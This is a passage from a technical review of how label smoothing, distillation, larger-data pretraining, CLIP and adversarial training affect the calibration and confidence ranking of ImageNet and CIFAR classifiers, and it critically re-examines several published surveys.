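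The derivation gives the direction of the effect but not its size. If the network gives both predictions above a confidence of 0.95, the gradients on their top logits are 0 and 0.65 without smoothing, and about 0.095 and 0.68 with it. Training pushes the doubtful prediction down much harder in both cases, and smoothing shrinks the difference between the two gradients by only 10%, from 0.65 to 0.585. It isn't clear how a correction that is 10% weaker could nearly triple the number of confident errors.

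This may be partly because smoothed targets limit confidence. With three classes and a smoothing weight of 0.1, the target is (0.933, 0.033, 0.033) for every image of the first class, easy or hard. Training stops widening the gap between the top logit and the others once it reaches $\ln(0.933/0.033) \approx 3.3$. With one-hot labels, training keeps widening the gap, so an easy image that the network learns early can end up with a much wider gap than a hard one that it barely learns. Smoothing gives every image that the network fits the same gap, so the gap no longer shows which images were hard. This too is an inference, which Xia and colleagues did not test.

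A teacher's probabilities needn't cause either problem. They give easy and hard images different targets, as in the earlier husky example, so there is no common ceiling. The gradient argument changes too. If a teacher with probabilities $q_k$ and weight $\lambda$ takes the place of uniform smoothing, the added part of the gradient becomes

$$\lambda\,(p^*_k - q_k)$$

If the teacher's probabilities equal the true ones, this is zero for every image, and good and doubtful predictions are treated equally. Label smoothing is the special case where the teacher gives each class a probability of $1/K$ for every image. Real teachers fall between these two cases, and the closer their probabilities are to the true ones, the less they should disturb the ranking.

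### Better calibration, worse ranking

Label smoothing lowers a network's confidence in both right and wrong answers. This can improve the calibration of an overconfident network even as its confidence becomes less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| | Vanilla network | Smoothed network |
|---|---|---|
| More confident group | 60 images at 0.99, 60 right | 60 images at 0.90, 54 right |
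| Less confident group | 40 images at 0.90, 20 right | 40 images at 0.65, 26 right |
| ECE | 0.166 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.69 |
| Coverage at 99% accuracy | 60% | 0 |

The vanilla network's ECE is $0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.40 = 0.166$, nearly all of it from the less confident group. In the smoothed network, each group's accuracy equals its confidence, so the ECE is zero. But six of its errors have moved into the more confident group, where no threshold can separate them from the correct answers.

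If two networks differ in smoothing as well as in the method under test, the one with more smoothing can therefore have an advantage in ECE, and the one with less can have an advantage in AUROC. In DeiT-style pairs, the distilled network has less smoothing, which may raise its AUROC. The effect on its ECE depends on whether the undistilled network was overconfident or underconfident.

This problem also affects Galil and colleagues' comparison with larger-data pretraining. They compared eight pairs of DeiT III models, in which one model of each pair was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and found that pretraining improved AUROC by only 0.16 points and ECE by 0.01. They describe the pairs as otherwise identical, but their list of settings shows that the pretrained models used a smoothing weight of 0.1 and no mixup, while the others used mixup and no smoothing. The loss functions also differed. Smoothing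 may have hidden a larger benefit from pretraining, or the absence of mixup may have produced the small benefit. These pairs therefore don't isolate the effect of the extra images, and some of distillation's lead over pretraining may come from how each recipe treated its labels.

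## Larger pretraining sets in two later surveys

Two later surveys of public ImageNet classifiers found larger benefits from pretraining than Galil and colleagues had, and one ranked pretraining above distillation. The surveys measured different things and paired classifiers differently, so the results conflict less than they appear to.

### Little gain among the 523 classifiers

In the 2023 comparison, pretraining on ImageNet-21k slightly improved ECE but lowered AUROC. Even the eight DeiT III pairs improved by only 0.16 in AUROC and 0.01 in ECE. Galil and colleagues call both gains slight but don't give the scale of the ECE gain. If it is the 0-to-1 scale they mostly use for ECE, 0.01 is one percentage point, nearly twice the ECE of their best-calibrated network.

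They also looked at Plex, a family of large, modified vision transformers that Dustin Tran and colleagues designed to give good uncertainty estimates. The largest, Plex L, was pretrained on 4 billion images, nearly 300 times as many as ImageNet-21k contains. It reached an AUROC of 87.7, compared with 88.5 for ViT-L/16-384, which has fewer parameters and was pretrained only on ImageNet-21k. Eighteen transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k beat Plex L, including two small ones with 22 million and 36 million parameters, and so did one transformer with no pretraining.

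A huge dataset therefore doesn't guarantee a good ranking. But nearly all the networks that beat Plex L were also pretrained, and no version of Plex without pretraining was included. The comparison is better evidence about how much data is enough and how much the recipe matters than about whether pretraining helps.

### A different measure of calibration

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025) compared 326 public networks on nine properties, including accuracy, calibration and several kinds of robustness. For each training method, it compared the averages of architectures that were available both with and without that method. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k cut the average calibration error from 0.0048 to 0.0026 in 14 pairs of convolutional networks and from 0.0046 to 0.0027 in 16 pairs of transformers. Both differences were significant at the 5% level.

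These numbers look tiny beside the ECEs in other studies because they are not ECEs. Hesse and colleagues combine ECE with a second measure, the adaptive calibration error (ACE), by taking the geometric mean:

$$\text{CE} = \sqrt{\text{ECE} \times \text{ACE}}, \qquad \text{ACE} = \frac{1}{1000 \times 15}\sum_{c=1}^{1000}\sum_{r=1}^{15} \big|\text{acc}(r,c) - \text{conf}(r,c)\big|$$

To compute ACE, one sorts all the test images by the probability the network gives class $c$ and splits them into 15 groups of equal size, repeating this for each class. In each group, $\text{conf}(r,c)$ is the average probability of the class and $\text{acc}(r,c)$ is the share of images that belong to it. Both average 1/1000 over all groups and classes, so ACE can't exceed 0.002 for any network.

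Five ordinary ResNets in the survey have an average ECE of 0.0396 but an average combined error of 0.0021, about a nineteenth as much, so the two measures can't be compared directly. A proportional change in the combined error also doesn't determine how much ECE changed. When the combined error falls from 0.0048 to 0.0026, the product of ECE and ACE falls by 71%. ECE might have fallen by 71% while ACE stayed the same, or each might have fallen by 46%.

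Hesse and colleagues also did not measure AUROC or selective prediction, so their results cover calibration but not ranking. None of their comparisons isolates distillation, so they can't show whether it works better than a larger pretraining set.

### Where the improvement came from

The individual scores give a more mixed picture than the averages. The table shows the combined error for some of the networks.

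| Network | ImageNet-1k only | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 0.0027 | 0.0040 |
| EfficientNet-V2-L | 0.0052 | 0.0046 |
| DeiT III, large | 0.0031 | 0.0024 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0021 | 0.0012 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.0023 | 0.0011 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.0038 | 0.0011 |
| TinyViT-5M | 0.0110 | 0.0041 |

The first three networks belong to families that Galil and colleagues also used for their pretraining pairs. One got worse and two got modestly better, which fits the slight improvement in ECE they reported. The larger improvements further down the table come from pairs that differ in more than the amount of data.

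For the two ResNets, the network without pretraining is the original design by Kaiming He and colleagues, and its pretrained partner comes from BiT, a later project by Alexander Kolesnikov and colleagues with its own training recipe. The pretrained ViT-B/32 comes from Steiner's recipe, one of those that gave excellent results in the 2023 comparison. Its partner without pretraining is probably torchvision's, which belonged to the weaker group. It cannot come from the original vision transformer recipe, because the public networks from that recipe were all pretrained. Steiner's recipe does well even without extra data. A small transformer trained with it on ImageNet-1k alone has a combined error of 0.0018, lower than the 0.0027 average of the pretrained transformers.

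TinyViT is the hardest case to interpret. Kan Wu and colleagues introduced it with a fast method for distillation during pretraining, so the pretrained version probably had a teacher as well as more images. Its error fell by nearly two thirds, and the survey attributes the whole improvement to dataset size.

Newer architectures also affect the average. The four original ConvNeXt networks have an average combined error of 0.0078 when trained on ImageNet-1k alone, and they account for nearly half the total error of the 14 convolutional networks without pretraining. Galil and colleagues' pretraining pairs included no ConvNeXt networks. The average has more room to improve when a survey includes a badly calibrated family, whatever causes the improvement.

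### Fine-tuning can undo good calibration

The last stage of training determines a pretrained network's final confidence values, and the survey has evidence that this stage matters a lot. It includes networks with self-supervised pretraining, which learn from images without labels, for example by reconstructing hidden patches. Developers can adapt such a network to ImageNet-1k by freezing it and training only a new output layer, called a linear probe, or by fine-tuning all its weights.

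With a linear probe, the average combined error was 0.0029, compared with 0.0047 for ordinary networks. With full fine-tuning it was 0.0045, compared with 0.0034 for ordinary networks, although this difference was not statistically significant. The two comparisons use different sets of networks, but a few networks appear in both. One is DINOv2, a large vision transformer pretrained on 142 million images. With the same pretraining and nearly the same accuracy (86% and 87%), it has an error of 0.0010 with a linear probe and 0.0050 after full fine-tuning.

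Hesse and colleagues did that fine-tuning themselves, following the DeiT III recipe and using CutMix. CutMix's mixed labels push a network towards lower confidence, so they may have caused the damage, but nobody has tested this by fine-tuning DINOv2 without them. A ResNet-50 and Hiera-B, a transformer, also had higher errors with full fine-tuning (0.0201 and 0.0130) than with a linear probe (0.0084 and 0.0030). A ViT-B/16 pretrained to reconstruct hidden patches had a lower error with fine-tuning (0.0049) than with a probe (0.0073). Linear probes are not a general solution, because they lowered Hiera-B's accuracy by 20 points.

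These differences are as large as the average effect of ImageNet-21k, and they occur with no change in the pretraining data. If one model in a pair was pretrained and then fine-tuned, while the other was trained from random weights in a long run on ImageNet-1k, the fine-tuning stage can therefore cause a difference in calibration. The DeiT III pairs have this problem too, because the two versions used different training recipes.

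### Extra images labelled by a teacher

In both of the survey's semi-supervised methods, a teacher labels the extra images for a student. Across 13 pairs, the average combined error rose from 0.0048 to 0.0059, a difference that was not statistically significant. This average combines contrasting results from the two methods.

| Network | Semi-supervised method | Ordinary training | Semi-supervised |
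|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | Noisy Student | 0.0034 | 0.0037 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | Noisy Student | 0.0049 | 0.0043 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | Noisy Student | 0.0065 | 0.0048 |
| ResNet-18 | Yalniz and colleagues | 0.0018 | 0.0060 |
| ResNet-50 | Yalniz and colleagues | 0.0021 | 0.0022 |
| ResNeXt-50 | Yalniz and colleagues | 0.0026 | 0.0094 |
| ResNeXt-101 | Yalniz and colleagues | 0.0029 | 0.0121 |

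Noisy Student, which used 300 million images, improved calibration or changed it little. The method by Zeki Yalniz and colleagues, used here with a larger set of about a billion Instagram images, made calibration much worse in three of the four networks.

These networks count as distilled under a broad definition, and Hesse and colleagues mark the Noisy Student version of EfficientNet-B6 as distilled in their list of the best networks. Under that definition, students like ResNet-18, whose combined error more than tripled, would be exceptions to Galil and colleagues' finding that distillation almost always improves calibration.

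However, these pairs are not a fair test of distillation. Each student was also trained on a vast number of extra images, so its results don't show how much the teacher's labels contributed.

### Longer training and the choice of networks

Pretraining also increases the total amount of training, which might itself change calibration. Matthias Minderer and colleagues had found that longer training worsened the calibration of BiT networks. Hesse and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using Ross Wightman and colleagues' A1, A2 and A3 recipes, which make 600, 300 and 100 passes through the training set. Across 19 architectures, A1 and A2 gave a lower average combined error than ordinary training.

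They then repeated the comparison with five ResNets, the closest public match they had for the BiT networks, and found that longer training made calibration worse after all. They attribute the reversal to the choice of networks, but they also changed the measure, reporting plain ECE for the five ResNets and the combined error for the 19 architectures. The second row of this table fills in the missing result by averaging the five ResNets' individual combined errors.

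| Networks | Measure | Ordinary training | A2 (300 passes) | A1 (600 passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ResNets | ECE | 0.0396 | 0.1025 | 0.0845 |
| 5 ResNets | Combined error | 0.0021 | 0.0026 | 0.0039 |
| 19 architectures | Combined error | 0.0044 | 0.0026 | 0.0030 |

The five ResNets do worse with the longer recipes on both measures, so the choice of networks explains the reversal. The choice of measure still matters, because A2 is the worse of the two recipes by ECE but the better by the combined error.

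The average improvement over 19 architectures also depends on three networks whose ordinary versions are very badly calibrated: EfficientNet-B4 (0.0132), ResNet-50d (0.0124) and SENet-154 (0.0091). Without these three, the average combined error is about 0.0031 for ordinary training and 0.0030 for A1. A1 raised the error in ten of the 19 architectures. Wightman's recipes also change the loss, the augmentation and the optimizer, not just the length of training. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that longer training helps or hurts.

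### Giving a less specific answer

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), two of whom had also worked on the 2023 comparison, studied 1,115 ImageNet classifiers in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*. They started from the drawback that an ordinary selective classifier gives no information when it abstains. Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.40 for husky, 0.35 for malamute and 0.20 for other dogs. With a threshold of 0.9, an ordinary selective classifier abstains, even though the probabilities for dogs add up to 0.95.

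A hierarchical selective classifier can give a general answer such as "dog". It uses a tree in which each ImageNet class belongs to more general classes, and the probability of a general class is the sum of the probabilities of the classes under it. The classifier starts at the most probable specific class and climbs the tree until the probability reaches a set threshold. If it reaches the top class, which includes everything, it has in effect abstained.

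An answer that covers $n$ of the 1,000 classes has a coverage of

$$1 - \frac{\ln n}{\ln 1000}$$

An exact class therefore has a coverage of 1, a group of ten classes 2/3, a group of a hundred 1/3, and the top of the tree 0. An answer is correct if it is the true class or a group containing it. Plotting the error rate against average coverage gives a hierarchical risk-coverage curve. The study's main measure is the area under this curve, called hAURC, and lower is better. Goren and colleagues apply temperature scaling before the climb, so a training method improves its hAURC little by fixing miscalibration that a single temperature could have fixed.

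They compared training methods in pairs, as the 2023 study had. CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, came first by a wide margin. Pretraining and semi-supervised learning followed, and distillation came fourth, with a median improvement they describe as around 10%.

### How much of the gain is accuracy

Like the ordinary AURC, hAURC improves when a network becomes more accurate, even if its ranking stays the same. Goren and colleagues checked for this by listing the median gain in accuracy beside the median gain in hAURC. The last column of the table adds a rough estimate of the hAURC gain that higher accuracy alone would produce. All gains are relative, so an accuracy gain of 2% takes a network from 80% to 81.6%.

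| Method | Pairs | Accuracy gain (%) | hAURC gain (%) | Expected from accuracy alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 16 | 7.90 | 38.14 | 32–54 |
| Larger-data pretraining | 61 | 1.96 | 19.47 | 8–16 |
| Semi-supervised | 11 | 4.12 | 18.97 | 16–31 |
| Distillation | 42 | 1.48 | 11.73 | 6–12 |
| Adversarial training | 8 | 0.85 | 5.92 | 3–7 |

The estimate assumes that the network without the method is 80% accurate, and it uses the ordinary AURC instead of the hierarchical one. The lower figure applies to a network that ranks its predictions at random, and the upper figure to one that ranks them perfectly. For distillation, accuracy rises from 80% to 81.2%, which lowers AURC by 6% with random ranking and by 12% with perfect ranking.

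Four of the five gains lie within the range that accuracy alone could produce. CLIP's gain is towards the lower end, so its lead might not reflect better confidence estimates. Distillation's is near the upper end. Only pretraining's gain clearly exceeds its range, and even this depends on the network's initial accuracy. For a network that starts at 85% accuracy, the range is 11% to 21%, which includes the observed gain.

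Goren and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy only partly explains the gains in hAURC, because the two don't rise in step. Their best evidence is that pretraining improved accuracy only half as much as semi-supervised learning did but improved hAURC slightly more. This suggests a real benefit from pretraining, but the medians for the two methods come from different architectures, and the median gains in accuracy and hAURC may belong to different pairs.

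Part of that benefit may be specific to the hierarchical task. ImageNet-21k has general classes such as "bear" as well as specific ones such as "brown bear". Pretraining on it teaches a network to tell bears from other animals, which the network must do when it replaces a specific answer with a more general one. That training could lower hAURC without improving the network's estimates of whether its specific answers are right.

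### CLIP and a missing scale factor

OpenAI's CLIP trains one network on images and another on text so that a photograph and its caption produce similar vectors. The original version learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. CLIP can classify ImageNet photographs without further training (zero-shot classification) by comparing each image's vector with the vector for each class name. A softmax then turns the 1,000 similarities into probabilities. Developers can also add a linear probe or fine-tune the image network.

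All the networks in Goren and colleagues' main comparison had received this additional training on ImageNet. In a separate test, adding a linear probe to zero-shot CLIP improved hAURC by 45% on average and raised AUROC for every network tested. The probe also makes CLIP much more accurate, so here too some of the improvement in hAURC comes from accuracy rather than confidence.

The two surveys disagree about calibration. Galil and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP well calibrated for its size. Their best-calibrated version, a ViT-B/32 with a linear probe, had an ECE of 1.3%, better than 96% of the classifiers they tested, though the probe made calibration worse for some versions. Hesse and colleagues found that 24 zero-shot CLIP-type networks had an average combined error of 0.0337, nearly eight times the 0.0044 of ordinary networks.

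The second result is probably an artefact. The similarities are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so a softmax applied directly to 1,000 of them can't give any class a probability above 0.0074. In practice, every class gets about 0.001. CLIP avoids this by multiplying the similarities by about 100 before the softmax.

The survey's numbers are what one would expect without that factor. If a network with 80% accuracy has a confidence of about 0.001 on every image, its ECE is about 0.80. For ACE, each class has 50 test images, and a good network puts nearly all of them in the top group of 3,333. The true share in that group is 0.015 and the average probability 0.001, a gap of 0.014. The other 14 groups have gaps of 0.001, so the average is about 0.0019. The combined error is then

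$$\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.0019} \approx 0.039$$

SigLIP-L/16, a CLIP-style network with 80% accuracy, has a reported error of 0.0384. The same calculation gives 0.036 for 70% accuracy, and a CLIP network with that accuracy has a reported error of 0.0357. More than a dozen other networks fit as closely. The calculation doesn't explain the lower errors of some of OpenAI's original networks, but the average still doesn't show that CLIP is badly calibrated.

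The fine-tuned version of CLIP's ViT-B/32 has an ordinary output layer, so it avoids the problem. Its combined error is 0.0020, about half that of the ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet-1k alone (0.0038). The version pretrained on ImageNet-21k has an even lower error, 0.0011, with almost the same accuracy as the CLIP version and about a thirtieth as many pretraining images.

### Different pairs under the same headings

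The two studies that ranked distillation against pretraining also grouped their networks differently. Galil and colleagues classed Ridnik's method, which uses a teacher during pretraining, as distillation only, while Goren and colleagues list it under both distillation and pretraining. The method had produced large gains in the earlier study, so including it could have raised the median of Goren's pretraining group.

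The later study also had more pretrained networks to choose from. Its 61 pairs include Swin and MetaFormer networks, as well as some pretrained on a 12,000-class subset of ImageNet-21k. It matched networks more loosely, requiring only that the two in a pair share an architecture, whereas the 2023 study also required the same training regime apart from the method under test. Pretrained networks often use a newer training recipe, as the BiT and Steiner networks do, so looser matching can attribute the recipe's effect to the larger dataset.

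Even with identical pairs, the two studies could have ranked the methods differently. If pretraining makes a network more accurate but slightly lowers its AUROC, the 2023 comparison shows a loss in ranking performance, while hAURC can still improve. Someone choosing a network to deploy has good reason to prefer hAURC, because fewer errors are useful however they are achieved. But pretraining's higher place in the later study is weak evidence against distillation on the narrower question of whether a network's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

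## Adversarial training: opposite findings and their causes

Different studies have found that adversarial training improves calibration, harms it or makes little difference. The findings differ partly because the name covers two kinds of training. One makes networks resist attack but lowers their accuracy, while the other uses altered images to raise accuracy. The results also depend on whether researchers test on clean images (ordinary photographs) or on attacked ones, which are altered to cause mistakes. Networks that resist attack, usually called robust networks, tend to be less confident on clean images than ordinary networks are. This can improve or worsen their calibration, and the available figures suggest that their confidence is also worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

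### Fitting a whole neighbourhood

The standard min-max method looks for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst alteration $\delta$ of each image, up to a size limit $\varepsilon$. For small images, researchers usually set $\varepsilon$ to 8/255, so no colour value may change by more than about 3% of its range. Finding the exact worst alteration is impractical for a deep network, so most methods approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

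$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\big[x_i + a \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big]$$

Each step moves every colour value by $a$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original.

A toy classifier with two classes shows how this lowers confidence. Let $d$ be an image's distance from the boundary between the classes, positive if the image is on the correct side. The gap between the two logits is $s \cdot d$, where training sets the scale $s$, so the true class gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{-sd})$. Suppose 80% of the images are at distance 3 and the other 20% are at distance 0.5. Every image is on the correct side, so ordinary training can always lower the loss by raising $s$, and all confidences approach 1.

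If an attacker can move each image by up to 1, the worst alterations leave the two groups at distances of 2 and −0.5. The classifier then gets the second group wrong, and a larger $s$ increases the loss on those mistakes. The average loss is lowest when $s$ is about 1.55. At that value, the classifier's confidence on clean images is 0.99 for the distant group and 0.68 for the near one.

This classifier is underconfident on clean images, where its accuracy is 100% and its average confidence is 93%. It is overconfident on attacked images, where its accuracy is 80% and its average confidence is 90%. A calibration result for one kind of image therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

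Adversarial training can also lower clean accuracy, because some useful evidence is easy to alter. Suppose that fur texture identifies the animal in 95% of clean photographs but a faint alteration can disguise it, while the animal's outline identifies only 85% but survives the alteration. A network that has to withstand the attack must rely on the outline, which lowers its clean accuracy from 95% to 85%. Real networks seem to make a similar trade. Hesse and colleagues tested 11 pairs of ImageNet networks on pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. Decisions followed shape rather than texture 29% of the time for the ordinary networks and 72% of the time for the adversarially trained ones.

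Losing that evidence can narrow the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. An ordinary network may be confident and correct about a photograph with a vague outline and clear fur. A robust network can use only the outline, so its answer gets low confidence even when it is right, and ranks among the errors. Adversarial training also discourages the output from changing sharply when the image changes slightly, which leaves more predictions with middling confidence. A uniform drop in confidence would leave AUROC unchanged, so the harm to ranking comes from the overlap in confidence between right and wrong answers.

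### When lower confidence helps

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, define a network's overconfidence $o$ as its average confidence on wrong predictions. Its underconfidence $u$ is the average amount by which its confidence on right predictions falls short of 1. These two numbers determine the difference between average confidence and accuracy:

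$$\text{average confidence} - \text{acc} = o\,(1-\text{acc}) - u \cdot \text{acc}$$

ECE can't be smaller than the size of this difference. In the following made-up example, adversarial training reduces overconfidence but makes calibration much worse.

| | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Average confidence when right | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Average confidence when wrong ($o$) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
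| Average confidence overall | 0.966 | 0.687 |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | +0.016 | −0.163 |

The ordinary network was only slightly overconfident, so the large drop in confidence made it underconfident. A similar drop could help a network that is badly overconfident after ordinary training. If its accuracy fell from 75% to 65% while its average confidence fell from 90% to 68%, the gap between them would shrink from 15 points to 3. Whether adversarial training improves ECE therefore depends on how overconfident the ordinary network was and on whether confidence or accuracy falls further.

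### Seventy-one robust networks

Grabinski and colleagues collected 71 robust networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences against adversarial attacks, and compared them with ordinary networks of the same architectures. Most of the robust networks were for CIFAR-10, and the rest were for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The researchers trained the ordinary CIFAR networks themselves, using the same recipe for all of them.

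The comparison is large, but its pairs are not strictly matched. The robust networks came from dozens of research groups that used their own training schedules and augmentation. Some robust networks were also trained on extra images, while none of the ordinary networks were.

The researchers tested every network on clean images and under two attacks. PGD uses the network's gradients, so it resembles the attacks used to train many robust networks. The Squares attack needs no gradients and alters the image at random until the predicted class changes. The table shows the average calibration error they report for CIFAR-10.

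| Networks | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Robust | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The ordinary networks' figure of 0.67 on clean images can't be the usual ECE of overconfident classifiers. Most of these networks are about 95% accurate, and confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfidence could produce an ECE of at most about 0.05. Underconfidence could produce 0.67 only if their average confidence were below 0.3, but Grabinski and colleagues' plots show that they are highly confident. The figure also hardly changes under PGD, which is odd because PGD makes these networks wrong on almost every image.

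One possible explanation is their general formula for ECE, which raises the gaps to a power $p$, averages them and takes the $p$-th root. The usual ECE has $p = 1$. As $p$ grows, the result approaches the largest gap in any single bin, which could well be 0.67 for an accurate network. Whatever the cause, the table is not good evidence that adversarial training improves ECE on clean images.

The finding in the paper's title is better supported. Robust networks were less confident in their wrong answers on both CIFAR datasets, with and without attacks. Grabinski and colleagues write that robust networks are consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

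Their results for ranking are less favourable to robust networks. On average across all the CIFAR networks, robust and ordinary ones separated right from wrong answers about equally well on clean images, and one of the two kinds of curve they plotted slightly favoured the ordinary ones. They also give AUROCs for six CIFAR-10 networks. PreActResNet-18 is a small convolutional network, and WRN-28-10 is a larger one.

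| Architecture | Training | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial, with modified pooling | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| WRN-28-10 | Ordinary | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WRN-28-10 | Adversarial, with learned activation functions | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |
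| WRN-28-10 | Adversarial (Carmon and colleagues) | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

All four robust networks are worse at ranking their predictions on clean images than the ordinary network of the same architecture, by 0.6 to 4.8 points. The gap is smallest for the network with modified pooling, the step that shrinks the image's internal representation. Architecture may therefore limit the harm, although the robust networks also differ in how they were trained.

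Lower accuracy makes the clean result even worse. The last network in the table is 89.7% accurate on clean images, compared with 95.1% for its ordinary counterpart. Traub and colleagues' AUGRC, which combines accuracy with ranking, is about 0.016 for the robust network and 0.004 for the ordinary one, where lower is better. A user who can abstain would therefore prefer the ordinary network, as long as nobody attacks it.

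Under PGD, the ordinary networks have AUROCs far below 0.5, so they tend to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. These figures are uncertain because the attack leaves very few right answers to compare. But AUROCs below 0.5 make sense, since a strong attack keeps raising the network's confidence in the wrong class after the prediction has changed.

Surprisingly, the robust networks have higher AUROCs on attacked images than on clean ones. The toy classifier suggests that this is because an attack of limited size succeeds only on images near the boundary, where a robust network already has low confidence, and fails on distant images, where its confidence is high. The new errors are therefore among the network's least confident predictions. The Squares attack also stops as soon as the label flips, so the network's confidence in the wrong class is only slightly higher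 than in the correct one. A high AUROC under attack is useful for detecting tampering, but it isn't evidence that the network's confidence scores can identify its errors on ordinary photographs.

On CIFAR-10 images altered by noise, blur, weather effects and other natural changes, the robust networks were better on average at distinguishing their correct predictions from their wrong ones. They were worse when the change affected colour or contrast, as fog and extra brightness do.

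### Two ImageNet results from one survey

On ImageNet, Grabinski and colleagues compared only five robust networks, between 52.5% and 68.4% accurate on clean images, with one ordinary ResNet-50, which was 76.1% accurate. The robust networks had lower ECEs and lower confidence in their errors, but the ordinary network was best at separating correct from incorrect predictions on clean images. That last comparison used a precision-recall curve, which favours accurate networks, so it doesn't isolate how well confidence ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones.

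Hesse and colleagues surveyed 326 networks and found a trend towards worse calibration with adversarial training, the opposite of the earlier study's finding. To find out why, they repeated the comparison with three architectures similar to those in the earlier study, and adversarial training again improved calibration.

| | Three similar pairs | Eleven broader pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WRN-50-2 | Two ResNet-type networks, six ConvNeXts and three transformers |
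| Measure | ECE | Geometric mean of ECE and a second calibration measure |
| Ordinary networks | 0.2722 | 0.0056 |
| Adversarially trained networks | 0.0876 | 0.0068 |

They attribute the reversal to the choice of networks, but the measure also changed, so only the directions of the two results are comparable. Calculating plain ECE for the 11 pairs, or the combined measure for the three, would show how much of the reversal comes from each change.

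The rise in the 11 pairs is also weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a difference this large more than one time in ten (p between 0.1 and 0.2). The fall in clean accuracy from 82% to 74% is much more certain (p < 0.05).

The average ECE of 0.2722 in the smaller comparison is suspiciously high. Elsewhere in the survey, five ordinary ResNets, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, have an average ECE of 0.0396, so the ECEs of those two add up to at most about 0.20. The three ECEs in the smaller comparison add up to 0.82. If two of them come from the same ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the third network, WRN-50-2, must have an ECE above 0.6. An overconfident network can have an ECE that high only if its accuracy is below 40%, far lower than that of any ordinary WRN-50-2. The WRN-50-2 would therefore have to be extremely underconfident, which can happen when a training recipe smooths and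 mixes labels heavily.

If so, the smaller comparison matches the direction of Grabinski and colleagues' result but doesn't support their explanation, because adversarial training would look good against a network whose confidence was far too low, not too high. The other possibility is that Hesse and colleagues used different versions of the ResNets in the two calculations. Either way, one unusual baseline could explain most of the apparent benefit.

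Within the 11 pairs, the effect seems to depend on the architecture. There is little sign of harm to the ConvNeXts, since the four ordinary ones have an average combined error of 0.0078 and two adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B networks have errors of 0.0075 and 0.0069. The three adversarially trained transformers have errors of 0.0083, 0.0081 and 0.0072. For the overall figure to be 0.0056, the five ordinary networks in the comparison that are not ConvNeXts must average only about 0.003, assuming that the two ConvNeXts that appear twice in the list are typical of their family. The harm therefore seems to fall largely on the transformers, which were well calibrated to begin with.

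Hesse and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.07) between resistance to attack and calibration error across all 326 networks. This correlation doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because other changes to a training recipe can also raise the resistance score. Wightman's 600-epoch recipe raised it from 0.12 to 0.47 without adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, networks trained with that recipe scored 0.05, while the adversarially trained networks scored 0.68.

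### AdvProp and ensemble adversarial training

In their study of 523 classifiers, Galil and colleagues drew their conclusion about adversarial training without testing the standard method. For the adversarially trained models, they cite AdvProp, by Cihang Xie and colleagues, and ensemble adversarial training, by Florian Tramèr and colleagues.

AdvProp uses altered images to improve accuracy on clean ones. It adds together the losses on both kinds:

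$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E} \Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f'_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) \Big]$$

The networks $f$ and $f'$ share nearly all their weights but have separate batch normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal values to suit the images it is processing. Only the normalization layers for clean images are used at test time. The network can therefore learn from altered images without having to give clean images the low-confidence outputs that are appropriate under attack.

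To make a network resist attack, ensemble adversarial training mixes clean images with images altered to fool other, already trained networks. This defends mainly against attackers who can't see the network's own gradients, which is a weaker requirement than withstanding the worst alteration PGD can find for the network itself.

Neither recipe should lower confidence as much as standard adversarial training. The effects on accuracy confirm that the surveys tested different things. In Goren and colleagues' later survey, whose adversarial group was probably similar, accuracy rose by a median of 0.85% in relative terms across eight pairs. In Hesse and colleagues' survey, it fell by eight percentage points across the 11 pairs.

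Galil and colleagues' conclusion that distillation helps more than adversarial training therefore applies to AdvProp and ensemble adversarial training. It can't settle the dispute over robust networks, because their study didn't include the type of training that produces them. Including it would probably have widened distillation's lead in ranking on clean images, since the robust CIFAR-10 networks had lower AUROCs than their ordinary counterparts. The result for ECE would depend on which ordinary networks served as the baseline. Their companion study of unfamiliar classes, which found that adversarial training made no real difference, probably has the same limit.

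### Six adversarial methods under the same conditions

For their July 2026 benchmark, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with six existing adversarial methods and one of their own. They used two architectures and four kinds of augmentation, with three random starts for each combination. Within each comparison, they kept the architecture, augmentation, type of optimizer and training budget the same, which removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons of downloaded networks.

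The simplest method, which they call AT, is the min-max training described above. TRADES separates it into two goals, accuracy on clean images and similar outputs for clean and attacked versions of the same image:

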